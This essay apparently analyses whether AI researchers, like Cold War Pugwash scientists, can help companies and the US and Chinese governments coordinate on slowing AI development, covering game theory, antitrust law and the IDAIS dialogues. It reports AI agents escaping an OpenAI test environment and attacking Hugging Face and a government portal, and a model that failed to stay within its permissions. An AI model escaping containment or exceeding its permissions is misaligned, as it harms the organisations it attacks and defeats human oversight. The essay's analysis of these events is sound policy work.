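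The nearest equivalent today to a scientist with a security clearance is the embedded evaluator, an outsider given the same access as a company's employees. Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, largely because the company used AI to help develop them. An outside professor could not have made this estimate from published papers.

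But the company decides whom to admit, whereas Doty did not need a missile manufacturer's permission to advise the White House. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, points out that METR receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties do not show that either evaluator has skewed its findings, but they mean that outsiders have to take evaluators' independence partly on trust.

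Researchers also have a kind of influence that Pugwash scientists lacked, because companies compete to hire them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

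The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the mechanism is real but suggests that candidates may cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the rival about why it lost them. He also objects that a leading company pulls its competitors towards more powerful systems as well as better practices. Recruitment probably works best for practices that are cheap to copy, because a company that gave up its best product to please applicants might soon have less to offer them.

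### Two companies deciding whether to wait

Suppose two companies have each trained a powerful model and must decide whether to release it now or make it safer first. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including profit and reputation.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A releases** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

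If B waits, A gets 5 by releasing and 4 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and nothing by waiting. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. They therefore both release and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

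Now suppose scientists convince both companies that a model released early will probably cause an accident that drives away customers, so that releasing alone is worth only 3. Each company then does better to wait if the other waits, because waiting together is worth 4. But a company that waits while the other releases still gets nothing, so each needs some assurance that the other will wait.

Waiting is better for A only if it thinks the probability that B will wait is greater than two-thirds. If that probability is *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* to A, and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. With the original numbers, A would have released even if it had been certain that B would wait. The scientists have made restraint possible, but only between companies that are each fairly confident the other will wait.

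Convincing only one company therefore achieves nothing. If B still thinks that releasing alone is worth 5, B will release, and A will do the same if it expects this. A needs to know that B has changed its mind, which is a good argument for something like the Pugwash model. Engineers who hear the same evidence together and see how their rivals react learn more about each other than they would from separate briefings.

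More companies make this harder. Suppose a company has five rivals, each 90 per cent likely to wait, and a single early release is enough to deprive those who wait of the benefit. The chance that all five wait is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, which is below the two-thirds needed.

A company could try to reassure its rivals by making a promise in advance. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. If rivals relied on this promise, the race would be much less intense. But they cannot count on it, because OpenAI would judge whether their values were good enough.

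So far the example has assumed that the accident harms the company that caused it. If it instead does damage worth 6 to hospitals and banks, and the company pays for none of it, releasing alone is still worth 5 to the company. Scientists may convince every executive that the damage is real without changing which choice is best for the company. Some executives will hold back because they care about other people, but they risk losing business to those who care less.

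A government can change the payoffs by penalizing early release. If the penalty is more than 1, each company does better to wait when the other waits. If it is more than 2, each does better to wait whatever the other does, so neither needs assurance that the other will wait. In that situation, scientists would do more good by persuading legislators than by persuading companies.

Real dangers from AI fall between these cases. In July 2026, around 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face was the victim, but OpenAI's reputation suffered too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No company could compensate everyone for that,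 so outsiders would bear most of the loss.

### How competition law limits an agreement

Scientists from rival companies can usually legally try to persuade one another, but legal trouble begins when the companies give each other assurances about their conduct. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, a test called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds as illegal without this weighing, including agreements to limit output.

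*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement of this kind, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A court might therefore never consider whether the pause made anyone safer. Even under the rule of reason, the court might not accept safety as a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Act.

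Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but high if the companies sign a contract with one another. Having each company contract separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

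The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused, and the states can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers say the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay six days earlier, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

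The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July letter, in which the signatories acknowledged intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The lawsuit does not prove that anyone broke the law, but company lawyers will have noticed that a public statement by researchers can be used as evidence of a conspiracy. Private meetings may worry them more. Pugwash kept its discussions off the record so that people could speak freely, but a court might ask why competitors wanted to discuss their plans in private.

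Antitrust enforcers are less concerned about companies working together on safety research than about companies agreeing on the pace of AI development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier company that had a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. That policy is a good model for comparing tests or explaining an accident, but it does not clearly cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

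Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the incumbents from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, says legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

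Kanter's answer is reassuring about research but leaves the harder case open. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation at all. Felstead had proposed in Lawfare in March that the agencies announce they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. He thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be cleaner still, because companies would not be conspiring by complying with it.

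*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to their companies as legal obstacles in addition to competition law. Cold War scientists who proposed limits on missiles did not face this set of obstacles, because governments can legally agree to build fewer missiles.

### What moved the companies in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote the policy that governs its most capable models and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge committed Anthropic to wait even if waiting gained it nothing. Competition appears to have been the main reason for the change, and there is no evidence that scientists had found the danger to be smaller.

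Four months later, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at the frontier verifiably did the same. This describes a company that would rather wait than race ahead if its rivals wait. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published by Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge because one of its rivals would always refuse. That could be right, but Anthropic did hold back one model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later said that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. A company that is ahead can wait for a while without falling behind, so competition limits unilateral restraint but doesn't make it impossible.

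The Hugging Face attack in July changed OpenAI's behaviour much faster than any argument had. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused some of its training, slowed development more broadly and paused work on its next model, Astra. In 2023, tens of thousands of people had signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asking all developers to pause the largest training runs for six months. Felstead notes that no developer did. Researchers at METR still helped after the attack by investigating how the agents had behaved.

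The employees' letter appeared about two weeks after the attack. The signatories wanted the government's help with pacing AI and did not ask their employers to slow down. thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter and that it had reached 1,224 signatures.

The letter is good evidence that researchers and executives agreed, but it gives little indication of who persuaded whom. Chief executives were among the signatories, and Axios reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped to shape the wording. He had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The letter probably made it easier for Amodei to go further, since he used its title for his essay.

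Amodei published that essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was rapidly speeding up the development of the next AI, a technical judgement based partly on evidence from inside his company. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and asked companies in democratic countries, and then governments, to coordinate on the pace of development.

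Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reported that Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan and that Musk did not commit to any policy. Admitting evaluators, the step Altman matched, was the least demanding part of the plan. Ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

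Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. This is a clearer case of influence by scientists, since somebody had to design the tests and executives had to accept the results. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to withhold the model, and it did not need an agreement with a rival to do so. The tests followed a summer of embarrassing incidents, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a danger to the public.

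The government took the lead a day later, when President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's underlying principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

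The signatories set no limit on the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that they chose no common auditor or testing method, so one company's clean report may mean something different from another's. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Trump got the companies to sign, but most had already accepted the idea of outside evaluators or lost little by accepting it. The most useful part may be their promise to meet regularly to set safety standards, since their engineers could then compare methods with each other while the government is aware of it.

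### Since October

Anthropic has since gone further on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead China's by more than six to 12 months.

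Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model to research more capable successors during that model's first 14 days, and delayed the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. If Amodei's account is accurate, this is the best evidence from 2026 that technical judgement can restrain a company without a law, an agreement or a new accident. But the people who made that judgement worked at Anthropic and didn't have to learn it from a rival at a private meeting.

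The sacrifice is hard to measure. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, that the company decides when its security is good enough, and that it had released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a prospectus filed on 26 October. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so some delay probably happened. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but funds that track a stock index had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

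No rival seems to have matched it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account and a weak source, says Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. If so, Anthropic waited while a competitor released models, as expected in the example when only one side holds back. Waiting has not been ruinous so far, perhaps because six weeks is a short time.

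All the leading companies now say they want rules. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Amodei asked Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from early December, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

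Eleven weeks after the first essay, though, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford. His objection gives officials a respectable reason to do nothing, and it has some force, since the cost of audits is harder for a small firm to bear. Exempting small developers would address most of his objection, but some of their models could be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

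The companies' scientists have therefore won much of the argument inside their own firms, but they have not secured the guarantee Amodei and Altman say they need that competitors will slow down as well. This fits well with Chatham House's view that governance lacks political incentives rather than foresight. Cynics argue instead that executives ask for rules they do not expect to get.

### Evidence that would settle the question

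The Justice Department could help show whether competition law really stops companies from cooperating on safety or only gives them an excuse not to. Companies can ask it in advance whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. Suppose it said it would not challenge a narrow scheme for pausing after a failed safety test. If the companies still refused to join, the law would look like an excuse. If they joined and kept to the scheme, the law had been a real obstacle, and private talks between their scientists would be much more useful than they are now.

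The executives have endorsed limits in essays and memos, which commits them to little. It would be better evidence of their sincerity if they supported a specific bill in Congress that delayed their own products, and kept supporting it after the lobbyists had seen the details.

Embedded evaluators could publish whether Anthropic started pretraining when it said and how it used the extra weeks. If rivals could rely on these reports, each would have some of the assurance that the example requires without signing an agreement. The case for a Pugwash of company scientists would be strongest if a second developer then delayed a profitable model without a new accident or a legal order. Its internal records would also have to show that its executives changed their minds because of evidence their researchers had heard from a competitor's researchers.

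## Whether American and Chinese AI scientists can play the Cold War role

Even if every American developer agreed to pause, Chinese developers would still be catching up, so the pause could not last long without some assurance from China. Scientists from the two countries might help provide that assurance, as American and Soviet scientists may have done for missile defence. People often attribute that success to the Cold War having only two blocs, which meant that two governments could settle the matter.

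### Two blocs, in the Cold War and in AI

Pugwash was never limited to two blocs. Its first conference had participants from ten countries, including China. Most Chinese participation ended in the early 1960s, around the time of China's split with the Soviet Union, though some friendships survived. The historian Gordon Barrett describes one, between the physicist Zhou Peiyuan and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's edited volume. By the time China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, the conferences had lost most of their contact with Chinese scientists.

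China's nuclear weapons did not prevent the ABM Treaty, because China still had so few missiles in 1972 that the two superpowers could limit missile defences without consulting it. But China did complicate the bargain. When the American government announced a thin missile defence in 1967, it gave a possible Chinese attack as the main reason, and Soviet planners had to consider what the same interceptors could do to Soviet missiles. Treating the world as two blocs was accurate enough for the ABM Treaty, but not for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have been useless if only the two superpowers had signed it.

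Whether AI has two blocs also depends on what people want to limit. If the aim is to limit the training of the most capable models, the United States and China may be enough for now, since they outspend the rest of the world combined. But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The countries that host those data centres could help enforce a limit on training, or help companies get round it.

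An agreement about how people use the models would need many more countries. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Such models are usually called open-weight, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download and alter them. Once a company has done this, its government cannot take the model back, and a user in a third country can try to remove whatever safeguards the developer built in. American and Soviet negotiators did not face this problem, because missiles could not be copied and distributed this way. Scientists from the two leading countries could still agree on what a developer should test before publishing a model, but their governments could not undo a mistake, even by acting together.

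Other governments also want different things from AI diplomacy. In consultations before a United Nations meeting in the summer of 2026, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. An American-Chinese dialogue about catastrophes would leave out what these governments care about most, so they might see little reason to adopt its conclusions.

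Third countries can still be useful as hosts and go-betweens. Three of the five members of the committee that ran early Pugwash came from Britain, and Singapore now does something similar for AI. *Strengthening global AI Safety* recounts that more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed there in 2025 on priorities for safety research. The next edition, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has sections on building secure testing facilities and assessing the risk of losing control of a system. Chinese and American researchers can meet in Singapore without either side having to visit its rival, although a hundred people cannot have the kind of conversation that Doty and Millionshchikov had.

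### The four IDAIS meetings

The nearest thing to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. (Noema places the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI summit soon afterwards.) The signatories of its statement, listed in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and former president of the technology company Baidu.

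CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces the statement. The signatories warned that future systems might escape human control and called for an international process to coordinate work on advanced AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration shortly afterwards, but the scientists probably had little to do with it, because diplomats must have been working on the text for some time.

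In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and agreed that nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. These red lines are probably the group's most influential work so far, but neither the US nor China has turned them into law.

The third meeting, in Venice, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, dated 8 September 2024. The scientists proposed that governments might enforce the red lines using early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to crossing a line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the chance of harm is low, and a government could require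 independent experts to approve it before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if somebody ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

They wanted an international body to bring together national safety authorities and ensure that each state introduced a minimum set of measures, such as a register of models. States could deny market access to developers that did not comply. They also asked governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for independent research on safety and verification, eventually at a level equal to a third of all spending on AI research and development. Some of this money would fund ways for states to check each other's claims, such as independent audits or mechanisms built into AI chips.

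Nathan Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute hosted the meeting, wrote in Noema that this was the first such consensus between leading scientists from East and West. The consensus is detailed, but it is hard to tell from a text written for publication whether the meeting changed anyone's mind. Bengio and Russell, at least, had already been worried about losing control of AI for some time. Gardels also thinks that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside can counter the ambitions of companies and governments. Few people meet both requirements, because most of those with inside knowledge of the newest models work for the companies.

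The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, took part. Hinton and more than 20 other experts signed the resulting consensus, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. They asked for red lines, for research into systems that are safe by design, and for governments and researchers to keep AI under human control.

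The meeting was held alongside the World AI Conference, which was opened by Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that Hinton also discussed safety privately with Chinese officials. No earlier IDAIS meeting is known to have brought a Western participant so close to the Chinese government. As of March 2026, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* listed no later dialogue.

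### Whether the scientists reached Xi

A year after the Shanghai meeting, in July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the same conference that governments must keep improving their measures to prevent a loss of control over AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), features this speech most prominently. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development, so it has an interest in showing that China would take part. But DigiChina's *Forum*, which collects comments from China specialists at Stanford and elsewhere, confirms that this was the first time Xi is known to have specifically mentioned the risk of losing control of AI.

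The scientists at IDAIS had by then been warning about this risk for nearly three years, but there are two reasons to be cautious about crediting them. The first is that Chinese leaders had other sources. Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who briefed the Politburo (the party's top leadership) in April 2025, was warning that summer that self-improving AI could escape control. Foreign colleagues might have influenced him, or he might have reached this conclusion on his own, as some Soviet citizens did about missile defence.

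The other reason is that Xi may mean something different. One contributor to the DigiChina forum doubts that Chinese leaders share the scientists' concern about misaligned systems. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay in which human control seemed to include preserving human judgement and power. A government could protect those by regulating how people use AI at work and in school, without making any developer test a model for deception. But the contributor also thinks Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" could indicate a new worry that systems will behave unpredictably.

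The scientists may have had a slight influence on Xi, but he could have adopted their vocabulary without being persuaded, as the Soviet leaders could have before him.

### Meetings with company staff and former officials

AI experts have also met outside IDAIS. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, and the largest Chinese AI companies did not take part. Advocates of a broader forum want roughly this kind of company involvement, but from both sides. OpenAI's staff could explain how their company tested a model, but none of the Chinese participants could say what Baidu or ByteDance would do in return. The participants have not published any results.

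The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its first leaders were John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. These talks resemble SADS, the smaller Soviet-American group, more than Pugwash, because they involve two countries, the same two institutions take part each time, and officials already know many of the participants. But they are less a dialogue among scientists, since knowledge of military policy matters at least as much as knowledge of machine learning.

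Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues for keeping scientists at the centre because they are more comfortable than politicians with admitting uncertainty and facing scrutiny, so they can take some of the politics out of a discussion. It also warns that politicians can co-opt supposedly independent experts, present their findings differently or blame them. Generals and former ministers are used to this, but computer scientists may not notice it until a government has already used their words in a press release.

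### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. People in unofficial dialogues had been discussing military AI for years by then, but neither government has said that the idea came from those dialogues.

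Nothing comparable followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing to begin new talks on AI safety. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that the talks would serve American interests by helping Washington learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Such an argument can win over people who distrust China, but it would hardly reassure a Chinese scientist asked to speak candidly.

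The first round of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in the United States in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. At a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for their governments to alert each other to AI incidents. They also agreed to continue the dialogue, and the White House said the next round would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

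It is unclear whether the November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing for it through the trade talks, but neither seems to have announced since that it happened. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in person when they met, as scheduled, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The two governments describe the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Centrum.cz's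 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems.

The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one includes a commitment about military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement would be enough. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

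None of these accounts mentions a scientist who took part or whose advice was decisive. Scientists may still have had influence, since Soviet scientists' advice to Brezhnev also left hardly any record. But the events of the summer are enough to explain the incident channel. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including an Australian government data portal, and officials could see that the next target might be in China.

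### Access to leaders

Participants' access to government contributed more to the ABM Treaty than any other feature of the meetings, and Chinese scientists seem to have better access than their Western colleagues. An AI expert has briefed the Politburo, and Chinese officials were willing to see Hinton. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account connected to the Chinese state broadcaster, drew on a core participant in the unofficial American-Chinese dialogues to explain what the November talks might cover. Being consulted by state-linked media is weak evidence of access to government, but it shows that the dialogues are respectable in Beijing.

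The best-known Western participants in IDAIS are not Washington insiders. Bengio and Hinton are based in Canada, Russell is a British-born professor in California, and none of them is known to have a position like Wiesner's or Doty's. Most of the people in American AI who can get a meeting at the White House run companies. If access matters as much as it did in the Cold War, organisers would need to invite people those executives trust, or scientists who advise the administration, even though both groups would be less free to speak.

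American and Chinese AI scientists have no obvious official to persuade. Kosygin and Brezhnev had commissions that dealt with arms control, whereas the officials responsible for the American-Chinese AI dialogue are a treasury secretary and a vice premier whose main business is tariffs. It helps that both men have direct access to their presidents and meet often. But they also have to negotiate over soya beans and Boeing orders, which leaves less attention for technical arguments, and they may treat a concession on AI safety as something to exchange for one on trade.

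### Frequency and timing

IDAIS began at about the pace of early Pugwash, but the gaps between its meetings grew from five months to about six and then to ten, and at least seven months passed after the last meeting without another. Some participants did keep coming. Bengio and Zhang signed the first three statements, so they had a chance to get to know each other that a single summit would not have given them. The slowdown is still a bad sign in a field that changes so quickly.

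Contact between leaders has moved in the opposite direction. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Xi has a reason to keep relations calm, since he is expected to secure a fourth term at a party congress in 2027. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but by November he was promising joint ones.

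Leaders now seem to want an agreement, though perhaps only a small one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes him more willing to talk. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan said an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

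If McGuire is right, scientists can help most now by making the small agreement work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The investor Stephen Wu similarly asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

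Diplomats cannot answer such questions without engineers. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would want to know within hours whether the agent acted on its own or someone sent it. American officials could say it was an accident, but they would say that even if someone had sent it. It could be very valuable to have people who had already agreed on which logs would distinguish the two cases, and who knew one another well enough to believe an unwelcome answer. This role is more modest than persuading a head of state to give up a weapon, and the existing dialogues are reasonable preparation for it.

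### Travel, chips and suspicion

The scientists first have to be able to meet. None of the four IDAIS meetings took place in the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel there, for fear they might reveal secrets or be detained. In December 2026 three American government departments warned companies that new Chinese rules could prevent some managers and employees from entering or leaving China, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the rules were not aimed at any particular country. The two governments may not have university professors in mind, but a researcher at a frontier company would have to think hard before accepting an invitation to the other country.

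Export controls are a subtler obstacle. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's commerce ministry said this violated what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures. The meeting went ahead, and a few days later China extended its suspension of restrictions on some minerals. Export controls do not automatically end the dialogue, just as the Vietnam War did not end the Moscow meeting in 1967.

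They do, however, affect what a Chinese scientist can safely recommend. Several proposals for AI safety involve limits on computing power. A Chinese scientist who advised his government to accept such a limit would be recommending something the United States has been trying to impose on China for years. His colleagues could reasonably ask whether the idea came from Washington. Soviet scientists had similar suspicions about missile defence, but Washington was offering to accept the same limits. Bessent, by contrast, said on the day he announced the agreement on military AI that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

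Suspicion falls on Americans too. Some of the American scientists at Pugwash lost influence at home because of it, and Americans who regularly meet Chinese AI experts in private may face the same risk.

### Whether state control makes the talks pointless

Critics often object that Chinese participants can say only what the Communist Party permits, so Western scientists who sign a statement with them may mistake government policy for independent agreement. Many Chinese participants read prepared statements in formal sessions, which is consistent with this objection.

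One reply is that Soviet scientists faced at least as much control, with a KGB colonel listening to them in Moscow. Surveillance was even useful, because a state that watches its scientists closely learns what they have heard.

This is a good reply to the claim that nothing useful can come of the talks, but a weaker reason to believe what participants say. Warnings about loss of control are now safe to make in China, since Xi has made one himself, so a Chinese scientist who joins in a general statement about it reveals little about his own opinion or his government's intentions. He would reveal more by criticising a Chinese company's safety tests, or by admitting that a popular Chinese open-weight model was easy to misuse. He is more likely to do that over dinner than in a signed document, which is a reason to give the dialogues' statements less weight than the organisers do.

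The comparison with the Soviet Union is also limited because the Soviet scientists who mattered worked within the institutions that designed weapons or advised on them, whereas private companies lead much of Chinese AI development, as they do in the United States. The party does have more authority over those companies than Washington has over OpenAI. If Xi decided that a certain kind of training was too dangerous, he could probably stop it at home more easily than Trump could. Evangelista saw the same advantage in the centralised Soviet system. But Chinese scientists would achieve nothing if Xi disagreed with them.

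### How influence would show itself

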